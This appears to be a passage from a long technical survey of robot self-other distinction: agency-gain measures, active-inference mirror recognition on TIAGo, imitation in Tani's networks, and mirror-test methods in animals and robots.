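When the system wrote a 9 and watched itself write, the estimate rose quickly and stayed high, even though the simulated pen made some movements that the system had not predicted. Kahl and Kopp then had it write a 1 while showing it a 3 being written. The estimate rose at first, since the two digits begin in a similar way, but ended at only about 0.2. The system was receiving correct motor feedback from writing the 1, but Kahl and Kopp kept that feedback from the level that calculated agency, to test whether vision was enough. The low estimate was therefore correct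 for the 3, which the system was not writing, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the system was not acting at all.

The simulation gives the same result every time it runs, so these two demonstrations provide no error rate. Kahl and Kopp also controlled when the system switched between watching and writing. They concede that critics may regard the estimate as little more than a tag on an action. A follow-up, *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021), describes the estimate as a minimal, non-experiential form of "mineness".

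### When the world is easy to predict

Error can also be low for an object the robot doesn't control, if the object moves predictably. If a pendulum swings in view while the robot babbles, a forward model that receives the current image can learn the pendulum's motion along with the arm's. The model's error for the pendulum is then low whatever the robot does, and a threshold on error would label the pendulum "self".

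One remedy is to ask whether knowing the action improves the prediction. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trains two otherwise identical predictors, and only one of them receives the action. The difference between their squared errors is the agency gain:

A = Err_world − Err_self

Err_world is the prediction error when the predictor isn't given the robot's action, and Err_self is the error when it is. The gain from including the action is Err_world − Err_self. For the pendulum, both errors are low, so the gain is about zero. For the arm, Err_world is higher than Err_self. If Err_world is 5 and Err_self is 1, the gain is 4, or 80% of Err_world.

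In Ye's simulation, the action a adds 2a to one of four wavy signals. Suppose both predictors handle the rest of the signal equally well. The one without the action has to guess a, so its extra squared error is 4 (2²) times the variance of the part of a it can't predict. If that variance is 0.5, the agency gain is 2. If the action never changes, the gain is zero, even though the action still shifts the signal at every step. When Ye trained the system to maximize agency gain directly, it settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared. A robot arm that repeated one fixed routine could likewise score close to zero while causing every movement it made.

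Ye worked around this by having the system compare four possible actions at each step and take the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. Over five runs, the predictor given the action then had 84% less error on average than the one without it. To check that the better predictor depended on the action, Ye set its action input to zero, and its error rose about 17-fold.

### Using an action without keeping a record of it

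Ye built the system in stages, starting with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a state from one step to the next. At first the network only predicted and took no actions. Ye argues that four conditions, in the order below, are enough for the network to separate its own effects from the world's and hold a readable record of acting.

| Condition | What Ye added | Result |
|---|---|---|
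| Persistent state | A state that the network never resets | Stable internal patterns, with 95% recovery after a disturbance |
| Causal action loop | Actions that depend on the state and change one signal | 74.8% of baseline accuracy recovered after the actions stopped, against 57.2% when matched noise had replaced them |
| Proprioceptive feedback | A fading trace of recent actions as an extra input | Detection of recent action rose from 12.3% to 56.5% |
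| Perception before action | Learning to predict first and to choose actions later | 66.3% detection, against 21.5% to 60.5% when the system learned both at once |

The detection figures come from a test in which the network alternated between acting and resting. Ye used a simple readout to look for signs in the network's state that it had acted within the last 50 steps. Without the trace, the readout detected only 12.3% of these moments, even though Ye had trained the network to make them detectable. Stronger actions added 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex readout found almost nothing. Yet the network compensated for its own actions when predicting the signals. Ye calls this the encoding gap, meaning that a network can use its action in prediction without its state containing a readable sign that it is acting.

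Agency gain doesn't show the gap. It was 80.7% of the larger error with the trace and 81.1% without it, because the better predictor receives the action directly in both cases. A robot could therefore score well on agency gain without having an accessible record of having acted.

It is less clear what closes the gap. Ye calls the trace proprioceptive feedback, but it is computed from the size of the network's own actions and involves no sensor in a body. At each step it keeps 95% of its previous value, so after 50 steps without action about 8% remains. The trace therefore preserves much of the answer through the test period by itself. This supports the claim that the network needs some channel for this information, but it is weaker evidence that feeling a movement makes the difference.

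In this experiment an action affected the signal immediately, so remembering it afterwards did not help with prediction. This may also explain why the network did not remember. Another of Ye's results supports this explanation. Ye trained two networks to register whether they were currently acting and then removed that part of the training. The network whose actions affected its signals, this time after a short delay, still registered whether it was acting with 94.9% accuracy. In a control network with matched actions that did not affect its signals, accuracy fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye replies that the training in the encoding-gap experiment directly rewarded remembering, and that the same training worked once the trace was there. But recurrent networks normally learn to remember by passing the training signal back through earlier time steps, and Ye prevented this.

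The evidence for the order of the last two stages is weak. Apart from the comparison of ways to choose actions, the results come from single runs. One network that learned perception and action together reached 60.5%, not far below the best result, and Ye accepts that simultaneous learning can succeed under favourable conditions. The system also failed to detect when another agent had acted, and several attempts to extend it to movement on a two-dimensional grid failed.

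### Learning from what one has caused

Detecting an effect as one's own need not change later behaviour. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, added a rule for deciding which events an agent should learn from permanently:

credit = ownership × agency × salience

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and salience means how much the outcome matters to the agent. Because the rule multiplies the factors, an event that the agent did not cause earns no credit, however important it is. If the rule averaged them, that event could still earn up to two-thirds of full credit. In one simulation, 300 events met all three conditions and favoured the right action, while 900 failed one condition and favoured a wrong one. The agent learned the right action with multiplication but the wrong one with averaging, which gives the wrong action about 600 units of credit and the right one 300. This result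 depends on the mix of events, since averaging also works once more than about 40% of them meet all three conditions.

Han then reproduced Ye's comparison in an agent that had to avoid a choice with immediate appeal but delayed harm. The agency gain was almost the same with permanent learning on (0.828) as with it off (0.825). With its memory of past episodes intact, the agent avoided the harmful choice in both versions. After Han deleted that memory, the version with permanent learning always avoided the choice and the other never did. The second result is unsurprising, because an agent without permanent learning or a memory of episodes has nowhere to store the lesson. A more informative control kept permanent learning on but shuffled the ownership of events. Its agency gain was still 0.828, but it never avoided the harmful choice either. In a harder task with 24-dimensional observations,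 the full agent made the safe choice 74% of the time after losing its memory, compared with 20% by chance.

The systems of Kahl and Kopp, Ye, and Han are all small simulations, so they don't show how agency gain or the credit rule would perform with a camera and a moving arm. Ye's network, for example, has fewer than 100,000 parameters and predicts a few signals.

### Poor models, worn joints and tools

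A forward model can mispredict the robot's own movements for reasons unrelated to other people. The Nao's network received no camera image as input, and it learned to predict the blue screen along with the arm. In front of a bookcase it would still predict blue, so the error would be high before anything moved. *Egocentric visual self modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation* (2025) proposes separating the model of the robot from the model of its task and surroundings, which would make a change of room less likely to disrupt the robot's predictions about its body.

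Wear has a similar effect. In the invented example above, suppose a loose joint adds 3 pixels to every error for the robot's own movements, raising the average to 5. The threshold of 4 then rejects 84% of these movements as not the robot's own. Averaging the error over four frames raises that figure to 98%, because it reduces random error but leaves the constant 3 pixels unchanged.

Tools change the body faster than wear does. *Ego-Foresight* (2024), which has a learning agent predict its own visible movements, gives the example of a robot that uses a tool to reach hanging fruit. A forward model trained on the empty hand would not predict the tool's motion, so the robot would treat the tool as foreign. Stoytchev's timing method would instead label it "self" as soon as it moved in time with the robot's commands. In a review of research on body representation, Hoffmann and colleagues (2010)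 think it very likely that bodies have several partial representations for different purposes. A robot could similarly keep one model for the bare hand and another for each familiar tool, and use whichever predicts best.

A robot can adapt to wear by continuing to update its forward model. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) describes a system by Zambelli and Demiris that does this whenever new data arrives. But if a person often moves alongside the robot, a model that learns from all the data will gradually learn to predict the person too, and the prediction errors that distinguished the person's movements from the robot's will shrink. To prevent this, the robot would have to learn only from movements it already knows are its own, but it needs the model to identify them. It can avoid this problem by babbling again while nothing else is moving, though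 a robot that works among people may seldom have the chance.

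## Recognising a moving reflection by active inference

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, based their system on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the difference between a model's predictions and what is sensed. They added a separate classifier to pick out the movements from which the robot should learn its forward model. With this classifier, their robot, TIAGo, learned to predict its own reflection in at most 20 seconds, then used its prediction errors to decide whether it was looking at itself.

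### Estimating the angle of one joint

Take an arm with a single joint. The robot has no direct access to the joint's true angle. It has a sensor in the joint and a camera that can see the hand, and both are noisy. In active inference, the robot keeps an estimate of the angle, μ, which the theory calls a belief. From this belief it works out what each sensor should register. The prediction for the joint sensor is μ itself. The prediction for the camera is g(μ), where g is a forward model that converts a joint angle into a position in the image. Each sensor then has its own prediction error:

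e_p = s_p − μ

e_v = s_v − g(μ)

Here s_p is the joint sensor's reading (p for proprioception, the sense of one's own posture), and s_v is the hand's position as measured by the camera (v for vision).

When the two sensors disagree, the robot weights each sensor's error by dividing it by the variance of that sensor's noise, Σ_p or Σ_v. The inverse of this variance is the sensor's precision, so a more precise sensor has more influence on the robot's belief.

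Suppose the joint sensor reads 20° and the camera shows the hand where it would be if the joint were at 26°. (These numbers are invented, with the camera error converted to degrees.) If the variance is 1 for the joint sensor and 4 for the camera, the belief settles at 21.2°, where the two pulls cancel. If the camera's variance is 0.25 instead, it settles at 24.8°. According to Butz and colleagues, vision is typically the more precise sense in people, while joint sensors are typically more precise in robots.

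### Free energy

Free energy is the quantity that these corrections reduce. Its general definition is

F = average of [ln q(x) − ln p(s, x)]

where x is the true state of the arm and s stands for all the sensor readings. The model's joint probability for the readings and the state is p(s, x). The belief is q(x), now written as a probability for every possible state, and the average is weighted by q. Rearranging the terms gives

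F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x|s)] − ln p(s)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from p(x|s), the belief Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so F can't be smaller than −ln p(s), the surprise of the readings under the model. A robot usually can't calculate the surprise, because that would mean adding up the probability of the readings over every possible state. But it can calculate F, and can lower it by changing the belief, which reduces D, or by moving the arm, which changes the readings and can also reduce the surprise.

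TIAGo's system adapts one from Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, which assumes that the belief is a bell curve centred on μ. For one joint and fixed variances, free energy is then a sum of squared errors, apart from a constant:

F = e_p²/2Σ_p + e_v²/2Σ_v + e_f²/2Σ_μ

The third error depends on the goal. The robot also has a belief, μ′, about how fast the joint is turning, and a function, f(μ, ρ), that gives the speed needed to bring the hand towards a goal ρ. The error is the difference between the two speeds, e_f = μ′ − f(μ, ρ), and Σ_μ is its variance.

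The robot lowers F by continually adjusting μ, μ′ and the commanded joint speed a:

rate of change of μ = μ′ + e_p/Σ_p + (∂g/∂μ) e_v/Σ_v + (∂f/∂μ) e_f/Σ_μ

rate of change of μ′ = −e_f/Σ_μ

rate of change of a = −Δt × [e_p/Σ_p + (∂g/∂μ) e_v/Σ_v]

∂g/∂μ is how far the hand moves in the image for a small turn of the joint, and ∂f/∂μ is how much the goal speed changes over the same turn. Δt is the length of one control cycle, and it appears in the last line because a joint turning at speed a turns by a × Δt in one cycle. The signs for μ and a follow Lanillos and colleagues' algorithm. Their separate formula for the gradient of F with respect to μ has the signs reversed, and a robot that used it would push its belief away from its sensor readings.

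The arm moves because the sensor errors have opposite signs in the first and last lines. Suppose the joint is at 20° and the goal has pulled the belief to 22°, so that e_p is −2. The error draws the belief back towards 20°, but it also raises the commanded speed, which turns the joint towards 22°. The goal keeps the belief slightly ahead of the arm, so the predicted angle is wrong at first, and the arm makes it right by following the belief until the hand arrives.

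### When the camera finds the wrong hand

Oliver and colleagues ran this model on iCub, a humanoid robot, using three joints in the arm and one in the torso. With only its joint sensors, the robot missed some targets because its model of the arm didn't quite match the real one. When it also used the camera, it reached every target by the shortest paths. In a later test, its average error was 0.67 cm, compared with 1.69 cm for inverse kinematics, the standard method of calculating joint angles from a target position. Active inference had an advantage in this comparison because only it used the camera to correct the arm during the movement, and the camera also supplied the final measurement.

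In another test, which matters more for self-other distinction, Oliver and colleagues took the visual marker off the robot's hand and put a similar one on a tool held by a person. The robot's goal was to keep the marker at a fixed point. When the person moved the marker sideways, the robot's belief about its posture shifted and its arm moved the opposite way, which would have corrected the error if the marker had still been on its hand. The researchers compare this to a body illusion.

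The equations treat every camera reading as a view of the robot's own hand. A low precision can reduce a reading's influence, but the equations include no check of whose hand it is, so TIAGo's system had to add one.

### TIAGo at the mirror

TIAGo is a wheeled robot with a seven-joint arm and a camera in its head. Lanillos and colleagues had it wave its hand left and right while it ran the following steps:

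1. Find what is moving. The program used optical flow, which measures how patterns shift between successive camera images. It took the centre of the largest moving blob as the hand's position and sorted the directions of movement into ten bins.
2. Check whether the arm could have caused the movement. A neural network compared the ten bins with the arm's own motion and gave a probability, p(contingent), that the robot had produced what it saw.
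3. Learn to predict the reflection. If the prediction error was too high, the robot collected pairs of joint angles and blob positions, keeping only those for which p(contingent) was above a threshold. It stopped after 200 samples or 20 seconds and trained a forward model on them.
4. Add up the evidence that the blob was its own hand, frame by frame.

The researchers had trained the network used in the second step only on the robot's direct view of its waving hand. It could still work at the mirror because a hand that moves left in the direct view also moves left in the reflection. TIAGo therefore did not need a model of its body to select the data for that model. It selected the data with a coarse test of direction, and the forward model learned the exact positions from them.

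The forward model was a mixture density network, which predicts a set of bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width. TIAGo's network took seven joint angles as input and had 20 hidden units and four bell curves. The robot used the centre of the most probable curve as g(μ), and the learned width served as an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty. The robot had no information about the mirror's position or angle and didn't need any, because the network learned where the reflected hand appeared for each posture.

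Lanillos and colleagues placed the robot, TIAGo, at ten random positions in front of a body-sized mirror and ran the experiment ten times at each. The pause between waves varied at random within a range of three seconds, so the movement had no steady rhythm. TIAGo did not recognize its reflection before learning, but afterwards it classified the reflection as itself in all 100 runs. It then faced a similar robot for the same number of trials. The second robot made the same waves with its own random pauses, and TIAGo classified it as "other" every time. When a person stood opposite and tried to copy the movements, TIAGo again classified the person as "other" in every trial, although Lanillos and colleagues don't say how many there were.

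If the 100 mirror runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Ten runs from the same spot are not independent, so the actual upper limit is higher.

The result with the second robot depends mostly on the classifier. TIAGo found no relation between its actions and the other robot's movements to learn from, so its predictions stayed wrong. But its predictions at the mirror had also been wrong before training. In a stricter test, the robot would learn its reflection first, and another robot would then take the reflection's place. The robot would have to use its well-trained forward model to reject a body moving where its reflection had been.

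### Adding up the evidence

For each frame, the program calculated how probable the hand's position was under the forward model:

L_i = −½ (e_vᵀ Σ_v⁻¹ e_v + ln det Σ_v + n ln 2π)

This is the logarithm of a bell curve in n dimensions. A camera image has two, so n is 2 and e_v has a horizontal and a vertical part. If both have the same variance, the first term in the brackets is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual position, divided by that variance. The term det Σ_v is the product of the two variances. The program then updated a running total:

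L = L + L_i + ln p(contingent)

The table shows this calculation for invented errors and variances. Positions are fractions of the image's width and height, so in an image 640 pixels wide, a horizontal error of 0.05 is 32 pixels and one of 0.3 is 192 pixels.

| Error | L_i if each variance is 0.01 | L_i if each variance is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.64 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | −1.73 | 0.26 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 79 | 3 |

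With a variance of 0.01, a frame with the small error is about 79 times as probable as one with the large error. Ten such frames would give a ratio of about 10¹⁹, although this exaggerates the evidence because neighbouring frames are not independent. With a variance of 0.04, the ratio per frame drops to 3. The variance therefore acts much like a threshold, and Lanillos and colleagues found it crucial for tolerating the robot's own noise while still detecting others.

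The classifier can only lower the total. It subtracts 0.11 when p(contingent) is 0.9 and 2.30 when p(contingent) is 0.1, enough to cancel most of the 2.64 that would come from an accurate prediction.

To turn the total into a probability of "self", the program rescaled exp(L) between a preset minimum and maximum. It then updated its estimate gradually, as Kahl and Kopp's system did for agency. The preset limits have to suit the units of position, because the program does not compare "self" with any other explanation. If it measured positions in pixels in a 640 × 480 image, every L_i would be 12.6 lower, and the accurate frame would score about −10 instead of 2.64. Nico's program weighed "self" against "inanimate" and "other", so a change of units would have cancelled out.

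### Copying and being copied

Lanillos and colleagues accept that TIAGo would classify a perfectly synchronized partner as itself. They reply that people also feel agency over an arm that moves exactly in time with their own commands. Any small delay or difference reduced the probability the robot assigned to "self", which explains why the person failed to fool it. They did not measure how small a delay the robot could detect.

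The program could also track only one moving blob, so it might have mistaken a person walking past in the mirror for the robot's hand. It used no information about touch or appearance, and it predicted the position of one hand instead of a whole image. For these reasons, the researchers say, the robot could not pass the original mark test. Later active-inference work on a "self-prior" adds a learned expectation of what the robot's own body is normally like.

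Another limitation comes from active inference itself. When TIAGo faced a person or another robot, its arm sometimes began to mirror the other's movements. Lanillos and colleagues explain that the other's hand acted as an attractor for the robot's estimate of its own body. The estimate drifted towards joint angles that would put the robot's hand where the other hand was, and the arm followed, producing something like imitation.

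This drift can also weaken the evidence that a hand is not the robot's own. In the one-joint example, suppose the hand at 26° belongs to someone else. If the robot trusted only its joint sensor, the camera error would be 6°. After the belief adjusts, the error is 4.8° with the less precise camera and only 1.2° with the more precise one. With the more precise camera, the adjustment has therefore removed most of the mismatch that should have revealed the other person. Precise joint sensors reduce this effect because they keep the belief close to the arm's real posture.

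### Tani's leaders and followers

Jun Tani's group, which built the 1990s robot that Gallagher discussed, has studied this tension between keeping a prediction and revising it to fit what is seen. *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world* (Tani and White, 2020) reviews a 2006 experiment in which people taught a humanoid robot either to push a ball from side to side or to grasp it in the centre, lift it and drop it. A neural network predicted the ball's position and the robot's joint angles, and a small set of variables in the network represented which action the robot intended. Once, the ball bounced too far off one hand and rolled to the centre. The prediction error rose, the network adjusted the intention to reduce it, and the robot switched to grasping.

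Tani and White link the self to such failures of prediction, as Tani had done with the 1990s robot. They propose that a failure turns an otherwise implicit minimal self into an object of consciousness. On their account, this would keep happening because limited training, friction and imperfect inference make some failures unavoidable. The experiment shows a robot revising its intention after a surprise, but it included no measurement that could show whether the robot was conscious of anything at that moment.

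The group's later networks use free energy explicitly, divided into two parts:

F = w × complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the readings. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from what the network predicted before the readings arrived. In the standard formula w is 1. With a high w, moving away from the prediction is costly, so the network holds to its intention. With a low w, it gives way to what it observes. (Tani's group calls a high w "loose" regulation of complexity, although the penalty is larger.)

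In *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition*, Ohata and Tani (2020) treat the strength of the intention as the strength of the sense of agency. They trained a simulated robot on three movement patterns, in which a wave with both arms led to a turn to the left or the right with equal probability. Raising w after training made the robot act more egocentrically, while lowering it made the robot follow the person. The network was too slow to run live, so the person was a recording and only the robot could adapt.

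Wirkuttis and Tani (2021), in *Leading or Following?*, replaced the recording with a second simulated robot. Both robots had learned to perform movement A and then either B or C. One had learned to choose C about 80% of the time, and the other B about 80% of the time. The researchers then had the robots imitate each other and measured how often they made the same choice. If the robots ignored each other, they would agree 32% of the time.

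| Robot that prefers C | Robot that prefers B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low w | High w | 56% |
| High w | High w | 31% |
| Low w | Low w | 42% |

Only the first figure was significantly above chance. In that pairing, the robot with the low w chose B 22% of the time by itself and 70% of the time with its partner. Wirkuttis and Tani conclude that imitation works best when one robot leads and the other follows. The change is good evidence that the follower adopted its partner's general preference, but the 56% agreement rate doesn't show that it matched individual choices. By the same chance formula, two independent robots that chose B 70% and 73% of the time, as these two did, would agree 59% of the time.

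These experiments use "agency" in a different sense from the comparator model. A robot with a high w sticks to its plan whether or not it can tell its own movements from its partner's. Each robot learned to associate its own movements with their mirror image and later received its partner's hand positions in the same input. The network therefore can't distinguish a partner that copies it perfectly from a reflection, and no part of the program checks which of the two is present.

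### Knowing or inferring one's own commands

The update for the belief μ does not use the commanded speed a. This is typical of classical active inference, in which the agent receives no efference copy (a copy of its motor commands). On this view, the brain predicts how the body should feel, and reflexes carry out the movement that makes the prediction true. The part of the brain that perceives and plans therefore doesn't need the copy.

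*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares this approach with one in which the agent knows its past actions. An action-aware agent only has to evaluate what it might do next, while an action-unaware agent also has to infer from its observations which sequence of actions it has been carrying out. The comparison used ten simulated agents of each kind, which had to learn how their actions moved them around a small maze.

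In a T-shaped maze with up to 64 possible plans, the action-aware agents reached the goal consistently from episode 33, apart from occasional lapses, and the action-unaware agents did so from episode 36. In a three-by-three grid with up to 256 plans, the ten action-aware agents first all succeeded in the same episode at episode 37, and the ten action-unaware agents at episode 38. Both groups then became less reliable, and the action-unaware agents' performance dropped more sharply. The paper concludes that agents without knowledge of their actions can perform comparably despite a severe disadvantage.

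An agent could easily infer its own actions in these mazes because it could always observe its position, each action had a fixed effect, and nothing else moved it. If someone picked up an action-unaware agent and put it down one square to the left, it would take this as evidence that it had moved left itself. An action-aware agent would have a record of a different action and could detect the conflict. So agents that navigate equally well may differ greatly at self-other distinction. The filtering circuits that Pezzulo and colleagues describe occur even in relatively simple organisms, which suggests that living things often keep information about their own actions.

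TIAGo combines the two approaches. Its belief update has no access to the command, but its contingency classifier receives the commanded speed. If a person took hold of the arm and waved it in front of the mirror, the prediction error would stay low, as with the Nao, so only the classifier could detect that the robot had not made the movement. Lanillos and colleagues did not test this case.

### What active inference adds to a forward model

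A robot with a forward model and a threshold usually takes its joint readings as correct. Active inference can correct them using the camera, giving less weight to errors from noisier sensors. It also uses the same errors to move the arm, so the robot can estimate its posture and reach with one set of predictions. Results from the iCub robot show that this helps when the model of the arm is slightly wrong.

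TIAGo's score for distinguishing self from other needs only a predicted position, a variance and the classifier's output. Any forward model that estimates its own uncertainty could supply the first two without minimizing free energy. Lanillos and colleagues did not compare their system with a forward model and a threshold on the same trials, so the experiment doesn't show that active inference improved recognition. It might sometimes make recognition worse, because it explains away errors.

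More recent work has distinguished self from other without active inference, and with more visual detail than a moving blob. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a humanoid with 29 joints and a fixed camera in front of it. A separate program outlined each of the two bodies in the image, and a neural network learned to match the robot's joint angles and heading to one of the outlines. It could learn this without anyone labelling the robot's own body, because the current posture should match one of the outlines in the current frame but probably none from other moments.

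The network chose the right body in 99.69% of frames with a person beside the robot. In simulation, with an identical robot beside it, appearance could not help, and the network was right in 99.50% of frames. It can also identify a body that is standing still, which TIAGo's optical flow could not do. However, Chen and colleagues paired the simulated robots' postures at random, so the network never encountered an imitator. A partner in the same posture would produce the same outline, and the network would have no basis for choosing between them.

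They then trained a three-dimensional model of the robot's body on the chosen outlines and measured how closely its predictions overlapped with the real body, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.90, the same as one trained on perfect labels. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in 10% of the training frames, the score fell to 0.87 and traces of the other body appeared in the model. With half of the frames swapped, the score fell to 0.11. A robot that learns about its body around others can therefore tolerate a few mistakes about which body is its own, but not many.

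The method uses no motor commands, so it answers the question of ownership and leaves agency aside.

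## Setting up a mirror test: procedure, scoring and controls

Nico and TIAGo only had to classify the figure in the mirror. The mark test also requires an action, usually touching the mark. The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the test for chimpanzees, and Beulah Amsterdam independently devised one for infants. They scored it so differently that the same behaviour could count as a pass in one version but not the other.

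### The two original procedures

Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, placed a full-length mirror outside the cages of individually housed chimpanzees for ten days. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, reports that the animals at first reacted as if they were facing another chimpanzee, but after a few days began using the mirror to groom parts they couldn't otherwise see. To check that they had recognized themselves, Gallup anaesthetized each one and put odourless, non-irritating red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The chimpanzees rarely touched the marks after waking, but when the mirror came back they looked at their reflections and guided their fingers to the dye. Three species of macaque went through the same procedure but still treated the reflection as another monkey after three weeks, and didn't use the mirror to investigate the marks.

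In *Mirror self-image reactions before age two* (Amsterdam, 1972), mothers secretly put a spot of rouge beside their child's nose. The table compares the two sets of criteria, which Hoffmann and colleagues take from a review by Bard.

| | Gallup | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of recognition | Touching the mark, along with fewer social responses and more self-directed behaviour | Touching the spot, turning the head to look at the nose, pointing to oneself or naming oneself |
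| Comparison | More touches with the mirror than without it | None listed |

A robot that touched its nose on every trial could pass by Amsterdam's criteria but would fail by Gallup's, because it would touch its nose just as often without the mirror. A robot saying its own name is even weaker evidence of self-recognition, since a programmer can make it do so whenever it detects a face.

Failures are hard to interpret in both versions. Toddlers typically start wiping off the mark between 15 and 20 months, as Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996) report in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*. But Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, gave 18-month-olds the rouge test and an alternative procedure, and found that the rouge test misses some children who recognize themselves. Broesch and colleagues (2010) compared children across cultures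 and found that most Canadian and American children responded to the mark, but considerably fewer did at rural sites outside the West.

In 1980, Gallup and two colleagues introduced a way to check whether an animal that ignores a mark on its face is simply uninterested in marks. They also marked places the animal could see directly, such as the wrist or belly. Monkeys that ignored marks on their faces responded to these, so lack of interest didn't explain their failure. Robots need the same check, because a robot that doesn't touch a mark on its own forearm may fail the mirror test for reasons unrelated to the mirror.

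### What passing might require

The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed two accounts of how a subject passes. His "inductive" account relies on two abilities. The first is kinaesthetic-visual matching, which means turning the felt position and movement of one's body into an image of how it looks. This image may be little more than a moving silhouette, as Boyle explains in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*. The second is understanding that mirrors show accurate images of the things in front of them. A subject with both can infer that a figure with its outline and movements is an image of its own body. Mitchell thinks these abilities make a pass likely but don't guarantee it.

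His "deductive" account is more demanding, and he regards its three conditions as both necessary and sufficient:

- The subject fully understands that objects continue to exist out of sight, and it represents its own body as one continuous object.
- It understands that mirrors reflect accurately.
- It can think of a body part as an object, so that it recognizes a hand as a hand even when the hand is separated from a body.

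From these it can reason that its hand is joined to its body and that the mirror reflects its hand, so the mirror must also reflect its body.

Neither skill with mirrors nor sensitivity to timing is enough to pass a mirror test, since monkeys can have either and still fail. Boyle describes Japanese macaques that learned to reach for food, or press lit keys in order, while seeing their own arm only in a mirror. In *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (2011), Anderson and Gallup mention capuchins that distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, but showed no explicit signs of self-recognition.

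TIAGo's forward model gave it something like kinaesthetic-visual matching but no understanding of mirrors, since the robot could have learned the same predictions from a live video screen. An engineer can test separately for some understanding of mirrors by placing an object where the robot can see it only in the mirror, then having the robot reach for the object rather than its reflection.

### All at once or by degrees

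Gallup's results suggested a sharp divide between great apes and all other animals. Supporters of this "Big Bang" view hold that self-awareness evolved once, in the apes' common ancestor. Gradualists, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, think there are intermediate stages, such as using a mirror as a tool.

Some monkeys seem to fall in between. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (2010) describes monkeys that failed the mark test but used the mirror to groom around their head implants and inspect their genitals. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* (2021), Wittek, Matsui and colleagues suggest that recognition involves at least two independent abilities: detecting that the reflection moves in time with one's own body, and understanding that the reflection is oneself. They write that pigeons have only the first.

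The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, challenges both views. Earlier experimenters gave animals days or weeks with a mirror before marking them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, instead injected a brown mark under the throat skin of nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered a mirror the next morning. Seven fish attacked their reflection at first. Later all nine made unusual movements while watching their reflection, which the researchers interpret as testing whether it moved with them. Within two hours, six had scraped their throats on a rock or the tank floor, the fastest after about 30 minutes.

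Sogawa and colleagues conclude that wrasse are self-aware before they first see a mirror, arguing that learning by association could not produce recognition so quickly. But TIAGo learned to predict its reflection in at most 20 seconds, so speed alone doesn't rule out learning. The result does show that wrasse don't need days of practice.

All nine fish had a visible mark, so most of the evidence that the scraping depends on the reflection comes from earlier experiments. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), none of ten wrasse scraped their throats before they had a mark or before they could see the mirror, and all ten did afterwards. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda and colleagues report that seeing a mark on another fish didn't make wrasse scrape their own throats. They concede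 that each of their experiments could probably be explained without self-recognition, and that injecting the mark instead of painting it may still be a weakness.

The evidence from beluga whales is weaker. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales rarely approached the mirror. The other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, showed 35 and 68 instances of what the researchers counted as self-directed behaviour at the mirror, compared with four and none at a transparent panel. The most common behaviour was blowing bubbles and biting them, which is less clearly self-directed than a chimpanzee grooming its face.

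A whale can't touch its own head, so the researchers counted a test as passed if the whale repeatedly turned the marked area towards the mirror. Maris never passed in 15 tests. Natasha passed one of the 13 that the researchers could analyse, with a mark behind her right ear. She kept that area towards the mirror for 85% of her time there, up from 35% before she was marked. But she already favoured her right eye, using it for nine of her ten sideways looks in the early mirror sessions. In some tests the coders could see the mark, so they knew which result would count as a pass.

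In 17 tests at the mirror with an invisible sham mark, Natasha never turned the sham-marked area towards the mirror. Her one pass in 13 marked tests is still no evidence of a difference, because a single pass would fall among the marked tests 43% of the time by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Natasha, since she came to the mirror after being marked in only three of those 13 tests. Mildener and colleagues rely heavily on the self-directed behaviour, which they suggest may be better evidence for animals without hands.

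### When training produces the pass

In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at spots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror. They then put a spot on the bird's breast and a bib around its neck that covered the spot whenever the bird leaned forward to look. Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness* reproduces photographs of a pigeon bobbing in front of the mirror and pecking at the part of the bib over the hidden spot.

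Gallup and colleagues object that the experimenters had taught the pigeons the response that the test measures. They compare this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They add that if the pigeons had recognized themselves, they should also have started preening in front of the mirror, and they didn't.

Researchers also dispute whether the result replicates. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (2008) describes a failure to replicate it. In *On the Columban Simulations* (1985), Epstein replied to an earlier report of failure, saying that those researchers had struggled to train two pigeons to use a mirror at all and had given up on one after nearly a year. In a later test, *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014), Uchino and Watanabe first rewarded pigeons for pecking a mark in the test chamber and then for pecking the same mark on their bodies. The pigeons then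 responded to marks, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, but Gallup's objection applies to this training too.

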